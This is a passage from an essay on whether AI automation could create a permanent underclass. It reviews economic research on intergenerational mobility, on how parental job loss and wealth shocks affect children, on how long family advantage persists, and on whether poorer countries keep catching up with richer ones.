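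Regions that lose their industries also receive help from regions that keep theirs. Medicare and Social Security brought money into former factory areas because workers elsewhere were still paying payroll taxes. If employment fell nationwide, payroll tax revenue would shrink just as more places needed it. A government could tax the owners of AI instead, but that help would no longer come automatically from regions where people still had jobs.

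## Whether economic losses pass to children

People who lose their careers to AI would become a permanent underclass only if their children inherited the loss. Rich parents usually pass on schooling, contacts, habits and money together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Layoffs, a land lottery and the abolition of slavery are useful cases because each suddenly changed how much money some families had.

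### How closely children's ranks follow their parents'

*Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014), by the economist Raj Chetty and his co-authors, uses tax records to compare the income ranks of Americans born in the early 1980s with those of their parents. Children whose parents ranked 10 percentiles higher ranked about 3.4 percentiles higher themselves, on average. Similar research on Denmark, one of the more mobile countries, found a difference of about 1.8 percentiles.

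A child with parents at the 10th income percentile and a child with parents at the 90th end up, on average, about 27 percentiles apart as adults in the United States and 14 in Denmark. An American child from the poorest fifth of families has a 7.5 percent chance of reaching the richest fifth, compared with nearly 12 percent in Denmark. If parents' income made no difference, the chance would be 20 percent.

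About 34 percent of Americans from the poorest fifth of families are still in the poorest fifth as adults, and another 28 percent reach only the next fifth. Poverty in the United States therefore partly passes from parents to children, but most children from the poorest fifth do not remain there as adults.

Denmark may not give poor children a much better start than the United States does. Rasmus Landersø and James Heckman found that children's education depends on their parents' background about as much in Denmark as in the United States. They attribute much of Denmark's higher income mobility to taxes, benefits and smaller pay differences.

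### Why fewer Americans earn more than their parents did

In *The fading American dream* (2017), Chetty, Grusky and colleagues estimate that 92 percent of Americans born in 1940 had a higher family income at age 30 than their parents had at about the same age, compared with 50 percent of those born in 1984. The fall was largest in the middle and upper parts of the income distribution.

| Parents' income percentile | Children born in 1940 who earned more than their parents | Children born in 1980 who did |
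|---|---|---|
| 10th | 94% | 70% |
| 50th | 93% | 45% |
| 90th | 88% | 33% |

No large set of records links children born in 1940 to their parents. Chetty and colleagues therefore took each generation's incomes from censuses and surveys, and assumed that children's income ranks followed their parents' as closely as they do in tax records for people born in the early 1980s. This assumption hardly matters for the 1940 group, because incomes rose so much that the estimated share of children who earned more than their parents stays between 84 and 98 percent under any plausible link between the generations.

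After 1940, the economy grew more slowly and a larger share of the growth went to people with high incomes. To separate these effects, Chetty and colleagues estimated how many people born in 1980 would have earned more than their parents if only one of them had occurred. The share would have been 62 percent with the faster growth of the earlier period and today's distribution of income, and 80 percent with the actual growth shared as it was for people born in 1940. Unequal growth therefore explains more of the decline than slow growth does. If income were not shared more equally, the economy would have to grow by more than 6 percent a year for people to out-earn their parents as often as those born in 1940 did.

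Fast growth from AI might therefore do little to raise absolute mobility if most of the gains went to owners of capital. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect median household income to grow much more slowly than the economy if AI progresses rapidly.

Relative mobility, however, stayed roughly the same for Americans born between 1971 and 1984. Children in the same economic rank as their parents became less likely to be better off than them, but families did not become more fixed in their ranks, so the fall in absolute mobility is not evidence of lock-in.

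### When a parent loses a job

*The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) followed more than 39,000 pairs of Canadian fathers and sons from 1978 to 1999. As adults, sons whose fathers had lost a job when a firm closed earned about 9 percent less a year than similar sons whose fathers had not. They were also more likely to receive unemployment insurance and social assistance. Sons from the poorest families accounted for most of the effect.

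In *Job losses and child outcomes*, Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage (2007) found that fathers' job losses in Norway had no significant effect on their children's earnings in their late twenties. They studied almost 59,000 pairs of children and fathers who had held steady jobs. Some of the fathers lost those jobs in 1986 or 1987, when the children were about 12 to 15. In 1991, fathers whose plants had closed were earning about 15 percent less than they otherwise would have. Bratberg and colleagues think the Norwegian welfare state may protect children from such shocks.

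The largest American study also found small effects, so the welfare state cannot be the whole explanation. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (Hilger, 2016) used tax data on 7 million fathers who were laid off when their children were between 12 and 29. A layoff when a child is 25 cannot change whether she went to college at 18, so the study used families with later layoffs to estimate what would have happened in families with earlier layoffs if the father had kept his job. The layoffs greatly reduced family income but only slightly reduced college enrolment, college quality and early earnings. One reason may be that American parents spend little of any extra income on college.

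Hilger argues that selection explains the larger effects found in studies of firm closures, since failing firms may employ fathers whose children would have earned less anyway. That could explain part of the Canadian result. But a small average effect can hide serious harm to poor children. Page and Stevens, in *Parental Income Shocks and Outcomes of Disadvantaged Youth in the United States*, found that firm closures had no average effect on American children but did lasting harm to disadvantaged ones.

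Finnish records suggest that a parent's job loss makes severe hardship only a little more likely for their children. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Socioeconomic Disadvantage* examined outcomes such as living on social assistance or being out of work, education and training. A parent's job loss raised the risk by up to 4.5 percent for sons and 3.9 percent for daughters. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 sons would have been on social assistance anyway, a 4.5 percent increase would bring the number to about 105.

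Family background also affects how well people cope with losing their own jobs. Kaila, Nix and Riukula (2025), in *Impact of an Early-Career Shock on Intergenerational Mobility*, found that after a job loss, Finns from the poorest fifth of families had twice as much unemployment as those from the richest fifth, and earnings losses about two and a half times as large. AI could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor families even if it displaced equal numbers of people from each.

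Economic losses may pass to children partly through their parents' contacts. About 7 percent of young American workers find their first stable job at a parent's employer, according to *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers* (Staiger, 2020). A parent who has lost a job is less able to help in this way.

### When a whole community loses work

Most studies of layoffs compare children whose fathers lost a job with children whose fathers kept theirs. If widespread job loss harms both groups, the comparison does not measure the harm they share.

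*Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024) used records of 57 million Americans born between 1978 and 1992 to examine how whole communities affect children. The table compares each group's average household income at age 27, in 2023 dollars. "Poorer" means parents at the 25th percentile of income, and "richer" means parents at the 75th.

| Income gap at age 27 | Born in 1978 | Born in 1992 |
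|---|---|---|
| White children, richer families minus poorer | $17,720 | $20,950 |
| Poorer families, white children minus Black | $20,810 | $14,910 |

Black children from the poorest fifth of families were once 14.7 percentage points more likely to remain in the poorest fifth than white children from equally poor families. That gap has since shrunk to 4.1 points, partly because more white children stayed poor. The chance of reaching the richest fifth hardly changed for either group.

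Changes in parents' education, wealth, occupation and marital status explain only 7 percent of the growing gap among white children. Employment in the surrounding community explains far more. Chetty and colleagues define a community as people of the same race and income class in the same county. Where fewer low-income white parents had jobs, low-income white children did worse as adults, even if their own parents worked.

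A factory closure could produce the same pattern by leaving fewer jobs for parents and, years later, for their children. To test this explanation, Chetty and colleagues looked at families that moved to counties where parental employment was rising. Children who arrived before about age 8 benefited, while those who arrived after 13 hardly did. Within a family, the younger sibling ended up earning more than the older one, in proportion to their age difference. The jobs available to adults in the new county cannot easily explain this, because both siblings could apply for them.

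Contact with other people's parents seems to affect children more than funding for local services does. Children's outcomes depend much more on employment among the parents of children born in the same year than on employment among the parents of children a year older or younger. A school's budget would affect children in all three years, but children mostly make friends in their own year.

Another study, by Elizabeth Ananat and colleagues, also found harm beyond the families that lost jobs. When local job losses reached 1 percent of the working-age population, eighth-grade mathematics scores fell. Inside Higher Ed reports that scores fell about a third as much for children affected only indirectly as for children whose parents lost jobs. Suppose 5 pupils in a year group of 100 have a laid-off parent and lose 3 points each on a test, while the other 95 lose 1 point each. Those 95 pupils account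 for 95 of the 110 points lost.

The small effects that Hilger found are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI put a large share of a community's parents out of work. But Chetty and colleagues warn that parental employment may be a proxy for other factors, since marriage and death rates changed along with it. If joblessness harms children mainly by bringing poverty, illness and family breakdown, a country that paid its jobless citizens well might avoid much of the damage. Payments would help less if children need to see adults working and hear about jobs from them.

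These results also show that the odds of escaping poverty can rise or fall within 15 years. Charlotte and Atlanta, two fast-growing Southern cities, both offered poor Black children born in 1978 very little chance of rising. Among those born in 1992, the chance in Charlotte had reached the national average for poor Black children, while Atlanta's remained below it. Most counties kept roughly the same rank, however, and national mobility was fairly stable because the gains and losses offset each other.

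### Robots and children's prospects

Few studies link automation directly to children's later position. Thor Berger and Per Engzell (2022) found lower upward mobility among Americans who grew up in areas more exposed to industrial robots. Like other local studies, theirs compares places, so it provides little evidence about mobility in the country as a whole.

Robots also reduce workers' chances of moving into better-paid occupations. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used 18 million résumés to estimate expected lifetime earnings for workers in each occupation and place, including the chance of moving to a better job. One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered expected lifetime earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two thirds of the loss, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations accounted for the rest.

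People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and many of them were probably raising children. When expected lifetime earnings fell, fewer people in the area went to college and builders started fewer homes. A 1.5 percent loss is too small to create an underclass, but AI could affect far more jobs than industrial robots have.

Petrova and colleagues also cite research on 19th-century shoemakers, who never regained their earnings after machines took over their craft. Their children had worse careers too, because they could no longer inherit their fathers' trade. By contrast, the young women who would once have become telephone operators found other work. Operating a switchboard was usually a job for a few years, not a trade that families passed down.

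### Fortunes that came back and a windfall that faded

Before the American Civil War, about half of the South's recorded wealth consisted of enslaved people, although only 21 percent of white households owned any. Emancipation eliminated that wealth, and slaveholders almost everywhere received no compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38 percent for the median white Southern household and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

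*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to compare white Southern families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Families that held more of their wealth in slaves lost far more. Yet by 1900 their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of families that had held less, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely.

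Marriage seems to have helped slaveholders' sons recover. In a 2019 draft, Ager and colleagues report that these sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own. They doubt that business skill explains the recovery, partly because the recovery was similar in towns, where the comparison families often owned shops or factories and presumably had such skills too.

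Most of the families still had their land, and Southern states passed laws that restricted the movement of freed people and gave landowners first claim on tenants' crops. The families' recovery is also measured against other white Southerners, whose whole region had fallen behind. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, Southern families passed on about 25 percent of their loss to sons in 1900 and 10 percent to grandsons in 1940.

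People freed from slavery in the United States started with almost nothing. Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues, in *Wealth of Two Nations* (2022), estimate that white Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans in 1860, 10 times as much in 1920 and about 6 times as much today. Wages allowed Black families to close much of the gap, but it has lasted more than 160 years. Discrimination in work, schooling and lending slowed their progress, so starting without wealth does not fully explain why the gap has lasted so long.

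The Georgia land lottery of 1832 gave families wealth at random. The state raffled off land it had taken from the Cherokee, and a winner's prize was worth close to the median person's wealth. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2013) found that winners had slightly more children than losers but did not send them to school more. As adults, winners' sons had no more wealth or income than losers' sons and were no more likely to be literate. Winners' grandchildren did no better at school either.

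Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that money played a limited part and that other things that run in families may matter more. They do not identify them, but they could be skills, attitudes or contacts. The prize was also only a modest farm, and the losers' sons could catch up by working. A family that won enough to live on for generations might have kept its advantage.

### Surnames and six centuries in Florence

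Other evidence suggests that family advantages last much longer than comparisons of parents and children imply. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in a Florentine tax census of 1427 with tax records from 2011. They found that people whose surnames were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5 percent more today than people whose surnames were at the 10th. The corresponding gap in wealth is over 10 percent.

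Barone and Mocetti estimate an elasticity of about 0.04, meaning that people whose ancestors earned 10 percent more earn about 0.4 percent more today. If the rate was constant over the roughly 20 generations between them, the elasticity was about 0.85 per generation, since 0.85 to the 20th power is about 0.04. Studies of parents and children usually find an elasticity of 0.5 or less, which would leave at most about a millionth of the original advantage after 20 generations.

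The comparison covers only surnames that survived in Florence, so it may miss families that failed and then died out or left. On the other hand, people can share a surname without being related, which would make persistence look lower than it is. Either way, a 5 percent difference in earnings is much smaller than the gaps in a caste system.

In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), the economic historian Gregory Clark tracked how often rare surnames appeared among doctors, lawyers and students at elite universities. He concluded that families keep about three quarters of their advantage or disadvantage in each generation, and found similar rates in countries as different as Sweden, England and China. He and Neil Cummins also found that English surname groups kept about 70 to 75% of their advantage or disadvantage in wealth in each generation between 1858 and 2012.

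Clark argues that income is a noisy measure of a family's underlying status. A surgeon's daughter may become a badly paid musician, and her own children may become lawyers. Income records show a fall and then a rise, but the family's education and connections hardly changed. Suppose underlying status persists at rate b, and a share θ of the variation in income reflects it. The correlation between the incomes of people n generations apart is then:

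correlation = θ × bⁿ

If b is 0.75 and θ is 0.5, the correlation between parents' and children's incomes is 0.375. Someone who saw only that figure might multiply by it again for each further generation and expect family advantages to disappear quickly.

| Generations apart | Forecast from parents and children alone | Actual correlation in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.281 |
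| 3 | 0.053 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.119 |

Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes most individual luck, so Clark thinks it reveals b. His critics reply that the average also reflects whatever the whole group shares. For example, if employers discriminate against a minority, the average for a surname held mostly by its members stays low, even if individual families rise and fall a great deal. Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan (2018) argue that Clark measured persistence between groups, which can be high even when individual families are mobile.

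Kelly Vosters (2018) tested Clark's explanation without surnames. She combined several measures of American parents' status to reduce the effect of noise in any one of them, and found persistence only slightly above the usual estimates. German research on several generations found a persistence rate of about 0.6, higher than data on parents and children alone suggest but lower than Clark's estimate. The table's general lesson therefore seems right, but the evidence doesn't seem to support a universal rate of 0.75. A universal rate is also hard to reconcile with how quickly mobility changed for poor white and Black Americans born between 1978 and 1992.

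Children who escape poverty may not lift their families out of an underclass permanently. If their higher income was partly luck, their own children are more likely to fall back into poverty than that income would suggest.

### If children could no longer earn a living

Most of these recoveries relied on work. The grandsons of slaveholders were especially likely to have white-collar jobs in 1940, and the sons of lottery losers could match the sons of winners by farming or earning wages. Under full automation, neither contacts nor education could lead to a well-paid job. Wealth would then depend much more on inheritance, as Trammell and Patel expect.

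Inheritance already matters a great deal for wealth, as distinct from earnings. Using Swedish records, Adrian Adermon, Mikael Lindahl and Daniel Waldenström (2018) found that inheritances and gifts accounted for at least half of the link between parents' and children's wealth, and education and earnings for only about a quarter.

Suppose one woman inherits $200,000 at 30 and another inherits nothing. Both save $10,000 of their pay every year and earn a 7 percent return. At 60, the heir has about $2.47 million and the other woman has $945,000, or 38 percent as much. If neither had ever earned a wage, the other woman would have nothing, while the heir could still have $1.52 million, provided she lived on state payments and left the inheritance invested.

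The direction of this effect is fairly safe to infer, but history provides little evidence of its size. Even freed people, who began with almost no property, could sell their labour, so none of these cases shows how long poverty lasts among people who cannot.

In an economy without wages, some fortunes would also shrink as they were divided among children. If a family's wealth grows by 2 percent a year after spending, it is 1.8 times as large after 30 years. Three children who split it equally would each get about 60 percent of what their parents started with, while an only child would inherit the whole amount. Marriage could help some families recover lost wealth. Slaveholders' sons regained ground partly by marrying into families that had kept more of their wealth, and ruined capitalists could do the same. People whose families had never owned anything would be less likely to marry into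 wealth.

Emancipation also shows that a government can abolish a form of property within a few years, so inherited property would protect families only as long as the law protected that property. Inheritance taxes could weaken this protection too.

Before full automation, family contacts might become more valuable. If AI left only a few good entry-level jobs, employers would have many similar applicants for each, and having a parent at the firm could decide who was hired. This fits the Finnish evidence that people from poor families find it harder to return to work after losing a job. Children without property could therefore fall behind while most adults still had jobs.

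## Whether poorer countries would keep catching up

A child's later income depends on the country of birth as well as on the parents. Milanović estimated in 2015 that the country people live in explains at least half of the variation in incomes worldwide. On average, poorer countries began catching up with richer ones in the 1990s, but many have stopped since about 2015. Full automation could make it much harder for them to start again, because catching up has depended on employing cheap labour.

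### Why a poor country can grow faster

A poor country can grow by buying or copying existing technology, such as tractors and mobile phone networks. It can also grow by moving workers into factories, because it usually has many people on tiny farms or in street trading who would produce far more there. The richest countries can keep growing only by developing new technology.

Capital is also more productive where it is scarce. If a country had the same technology as a rich country but a tenth as much capital per worker, an extra machine there would earn 4.6 times as much as it would in the rich country, and output per worker would be 46 percent of the rich country's. These figures use the earlier production function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a capital share of one third. Real countries with so little capital are usually much poorer than that, because they also lack the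 schools, reliable electricity and honest courts that make machines productive.

Economists distinguish two kinds of convergence. Unconditional convergence means that poorer countries grow faster on average, regardless of their other differences. Conditional convergence means that they grow faster than richer countries with similar schooling, investment and government. Researchers have found conditional convergence for decades, at a rate that would take about 35 years to close half the gap between a country's income and the level its own institutions can support. A poor country with bad schools and corrupt courts may already be at that level.

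### When catching up began

In 1950, average income in the United States was 17 times as high as in India, after adjusting for prices. The ratio rose to nearly 30 by 1990, then fell to 9 by 2017. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, by Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian (2021), documents a similar change across countries. They compared countries' growth with their starting incomes and found no reliable catch-up over periods that began before the mid-1990s. For later starting dates, poorer countries grew faster than richer ones in all three datasets.

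Poorer countries have been catching up partly because fewer of them have become poorer. The share of low-income countries that did so fell from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s.

Kremer, Willis and You found the same reversal in *Converging to Convergence* (2021). Their estimates imply that a country with a tenth of another's income grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly between 1985 and 1995, but about 1.6 points faster between 2005 and 2015. The estimate by Patel and colleagues implies that such a country grew just under 1 point a year faster between 2000 and 2019. The table shows how long catching up takes if a growth advantage like this lasts.

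| Yearly growth advantage | From a tenth to a fifth of the leader's income | From a tenth to a half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 70 years | 162 years |
| 2 percentage points | 35 years | 81 years |
| 3 percentage points | 23 years | 54 years |

The advantage shrinks as the gap narrows. At the rate Patel and colleagues estimate, a country would need almost 90 years to get from a tenth to a fifth of the leader's income, and 170 years to reach about a third.

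It is not clear why catching up began. Kremer and colleagues examined 20 factors that economists have linked to growth, such as investment, schooling and the quality of government. Countries had become more alike on 17 of them since 1985. But many of these factors stopped predicting growth. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on political rights in 1985 tended to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. Between 2005 and 2015, the score barely predicted growth.

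Perhaps governments only have to avoid disastrous policies. Or perhaps researchers in the 1990s, who had few countries to study and many possible causes to consider, mistook chance patterns for causes. Kremer and colleagues admit that the period of convergence could be a blip, although it still appears when they leave out countries rich in natural resources. Economists who can't explain why poorer countries started catching up will struggle to predict whether they would continue to do so with advanced AI.

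Rich countries also grew more slowly, which narrowed the gap without making anyone better off. Patel and colleagues think this mattered less than faster growth in poor countries. In *Convergence from Above*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Imam (2026) attributes about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to countries near the top losing ground, as Japan did after the early 1990s. He estimates the income that each country's investment, population and education can sustain, and finds that countries above that level tend to slow down. The method is rough, so the true share could be quite different. But if AI speeds up growth in the richest countries, this part of convergence could reverse.

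### The stall since about 2015

The development economists Saumik Paul and Andy Sumner calculated Gini coefficients for differences in average income between countries. With every country counted equally, the coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has barely changed since. Weighted by population, it fell from 0.68 to 0.44 and then levelled off too. But without China and India, the population-weighted coefficient rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to more than 0.62 in 2024.

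China and India therefore account for most of the improvement when countries are weighted by population. The unweighted figure, which counts China the same as Togo, also fell, so a fair number of smaller countries must have caught up somewhat too. Sub-Saharan Africa mostly did not. According to *Are the Poorest Catching Up?* by Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros, its income per person has grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 1990, half the world rate.

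The pandemic made things worse for the poorest countries. The World Bank calculates that the gap in income per person between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by about 10 percent between 2019 and 2025. Almost half of developing economies have not narrowed their gap since 2019, according to the Bank's June 2026 forecast, as reported in BusinessTimes Ug's *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind*. China is still catching up, with income per person rising from 29.2 to 33.5 percent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, according to Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*.

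The stall in poorer countries' catch-up growth began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. But because of the stall, many poor countries would be catching up slowly, if at all, when a period of rapid automation began.

### Factories and call centres

Manufacturing was once the usual way for a poor country to grow rich, because factories can employ people with little schooling and sell to the whole world. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 2013 that the gap in manufacturing output per worker between poor and rich countries closes by about 3 percent a year, regardless of a country's policies or institutions, even when the rest of its economy isn't catching up. Poor countries often failed to catch up because too few of their people worked in factories.

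Catching up through manufacturing has become harder. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), Rodrik showed that countries now industrialise less than earlier ones did, and that their factory employment starts to shrink while they are still poor. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked when income per person was about $14,000, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700. At its peak, manufacturing employed about 45 percent of workers in Britain and about 13 percent in India.

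Rodrik blames both labour-saving technology and trade. New machines made factory goods cheaper worldwide, and countries without a strong export industry had to compete at those prices. Asian exporters largely avoided this harm. Hagen Kruse and colleagues found that manufacturing's share of jobs rose again in several African countries during the 2010s. The growth was mostly in small unregistered firms, which tend to be much less productive than export factories.

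Service exports offered another route to catching up. Cheap phone and internet connections let companies hire programmers in Bangalore and call centre agents in Manila. Technology and outsourcing employ more than 5 million people in India, and outsourcing employs about 1.3 million in the Philippines, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

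But these industries have never replaced factories as employers. Five million people are only about 1 percent of India's workforce, and most of the jobs require good English and more schooling than garment factory work does. They are also among the jobs most exposed to AI.

### If cheap labour stopped being an advantage

Suppose sewing shirts costs $20 an hour in the United States and $2 in Bangladesh. A robot that does the same work for $5 an hour could replace the American worker, but it would still be cheaper to make the shirts in Bangladesh. If the robot's cost falls to $1, it replaces both workers, and the company may as well put the robot near its customers. Bangladesh could keep its advantage through years of progress in robotics and then lose it quickly.

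Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that labour-saving technology could reverse half a century of gains from trade. Poor countries could become poorer in absolute terms, because their labour-intensive exports would fetch less while they still had to buy machines and software from abroad. A few dominant companies, mostly in rich countries, would collect much of the profit.

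*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 paper by IMF economists, reaches a similar result from modest assumptions. In its model, robots replace workers fairly easily in both a rich and a poor country, and the only underlying difference is that the rich country is more productive. The rich country gains more from using robots because its wages are higher, so investors move money there from the poor country, where output falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country's loss can be permanent.

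Trammell and Patel extend the argument to full automation. The 4.6-fold return in the earlier example arises because each worker in the poor country has so little equipment. If machines need no workers, another machine earns the same return in any country, so having little capital no longer raises the return on adding more. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country's people owned at the start.

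Suppose people in one country own $10,000 of capital each and people in another own $200,000. If both earn 10 percent a year and reinvest half of it, their capital grows by 5 percent a year and the poorer country's income stays at 5 percent of the richer one's forever. The poorer country could catch up by saving more. If its people reinvested 70 percent of their income, they would start with $300 a year each to live on, and their income would take about 37 years to reach 10 percent of the richer country's.

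Natural resources would help some countries. Gulf states are already using their oil wealth to attract American data centres. But Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Foreign companies might also build robot factories in poor countries with plenty of sun and empty land. Those countries' output would rise, but the profits would go to the foreign owners unless local governments taxed them.

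The historical part of Trammell and Patel's argument is weaker. They write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but research on convergence shows no general catch-up before the 1990s, at least when each country counts equally. Poor countries had plenty of cheap labour throughout the decades in which they fell behind, so it was clearly not enough for them to catch up. It may still have been necessary, and the forecast depends only on that. But if a lack of expertise and competent administration held these countries back, AI could remove some of those obstacles long before it made their labour worthless.

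### Countries that build no frontier AI

Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), argues that Americans who fear becoming a permanent underclass are among those best protected from it. American voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies, restrains them or takes them over. Citizens of a country without a frontier AI company can't elect the government that has power over the companies that might put them out of work, and their own government can't tax most of the profits. Leicht assumes for the sake of argument that AI will keep improving fast and that American companies will capture most of the gains.

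Leicht also expects the United States to restrict access. Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026 to selected organisations, none of them foreign, and the American government intervened when the company wanted to add more. An executive order later gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. Leicht adds that the Trump administration used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, which effectively cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5.

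A permanent two-month delay would not by itself make a country fall further and further behind, though Leicht thinks its effects could compound. If the leading economy grows by 3 percent a year, a country that is always two months behind is only 0.5 percent poorer. At 30 percent growth it is about 4 percent poorer, and even if the leader doubled every year, the gap would be about 11 percent. For the gap to keep growing, the delay itself has to lengthen, or the leader has to use its head start to gain a lasting advantage. Leicht gives some plausible cases of the second kind, such as cyberattacks and financial trading, where having good AI is no use if an opponent has better AI.

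Leicht worries most not about poor countries but about "middle powers" such as Japan and the larger European states, which might shut out American AI to protect their own industries. If they did, they would keep growing and live well by today's standards, but become irrelevant to a much faster-growing economy elsewhere. A whole country would then have a low position relative to others, with no ordinary way out. Leicht recommends that these countries offer sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to American AI, and specialise in things that AI companies can't do without, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

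Few low-income countries have anything comparable to offer. Leicht says they are less likely to make the protectionist mistake because they have fewer strategic assets to misuse, but this is a small advantage. His argument about votes and taxes applies more strongly to them than to Japan, whose citizens and pension funds can at least afford shares in American companies.

### What AI has done in poorer countries so far

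AI seems to have displaced fewer workers in poorer countries than in rich ones. A study of online job postings in 84 economies, which the World Bank cites, found that postings for jobs that AI can easily do fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT appeared. The fall was much smaller in the other countries and not statistically significant. The Bank attributes the difference to lower use of AI there. It also estimates in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries.

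South Asia's office jobs are an exception. Monthly job advertisements there have fallen by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace. Hiring fell more at multinational companies' local offices than at firms that serve only local customers, which fits the fear that foreign companies will automate the work they once sent abroad. But advertisements are an imperfect guide to employment, and Indian technology firms had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, so some of the decline could be a correction.

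Better evidence on call centres comes from an early AI assistant that suggested replies to customer support agents. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied its introduction to more than 5,000 agents, most of them in the Philippines. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and beginners improved most. The company would therefore need about 13 percent fewer agents to resolve the same number of problems, though lower costs could also bring in more business. However, the assistant only advised agents, and newer systems can handle many calls themselves.

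Poorer countries are also missing much of the benefit. In April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. In low-income countries only 0.7 percent did, and in lower-middle-income countries 4.7 percent. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore about 36 times as likely to use it as those in low-income countries, although the share of jobs suited to AI was only about three times as high in high-income countries.

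This difference could slow convergence even if AI makes every country richer. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing economies. This cuts the developing economies' growth advantage from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points. At that pace, their total output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of about 25. Income per person would catch up more slowly than total output with or without AI, because poorer countries' populations are growing faster. The Bank assumes that poorer countries will continue to use AI as little as they do now.

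Other international bodies have reached similar conclusions. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could end a long period in which gaps between countries narrowed, though it also expected AI to add about 2 percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific.

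### What cheap expertise could change

The best reason to think that AI could help poorer countries catch up is that they have few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, so they gain more from another source of advice than rich countries, which already have plenty. The World Bank favours "small AI", cheap tools that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone.

There are some promising results:

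- **Health:** In 15 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, staff who used an AI assistant in 2025 made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients' recovery did not differ significantly. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study.
- **Schooling:** In Nigeria, secondary school pupils who spent six weeks in an after-school programme with an AI tutor scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not attend. The AI can't take all the credit, because they also had extra lessons with a teacher.
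- **Farming:** In 2025, India's government sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, made partly with AI, to about 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide when to plant.

In a Kenyan trial of an AI mentor for small businesses, owners who were already doing well improved, but those who were struggling did worse. The struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions that did not suit their business, while the successful ones asked for more specific advice. If this pattern is common, AI could help a poor country grow while its poorest traders fall further behind. The evidence on health is thin. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

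Access to AI may be less of a problem than Leicht fears. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Anyone can download and adapt open-weight models, and no foreign government can switch off a copy already running on a local computer. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best of them about three months behind the best public closed models, a delay that a clinic needing help to recognise pneumonia can accept.

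The supply of open models may not last, because the companies that release them can stop. The share of important new models that are open has been falling since 2020, and Leicht thinks Chinese companies are becoming less willing to publish theirs. Users also need electricity and internet access. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack reliable internet access.

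Cheap expertise from AI would help people most while they can still earn a living from their work. A farmer with a better forecast can grow more maize, and a teenager with a good tutor can get a better job. Under full automation, AI might still keep people healthy and teach their children, but it would not give a country without capital a source of income.

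## Whether governments could prevent or reverse an underclass

Governments already support many people who do not work, including children, pensioners and disabled people. Some economists therefore think a permanent underclass would result from political choices, however capable machines become.

### Whether technology or policy held wages down

In a May discussion of AI, economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank with close ties to unions, called their level of alarm "pretty low". They think technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the gains. Typical American workers' pay has lagged behind productivity since 1979, and Bivens and Zipperer blame the decline of unions, a minimum wage that Congress rarely raised, and long periods of high unemployment.

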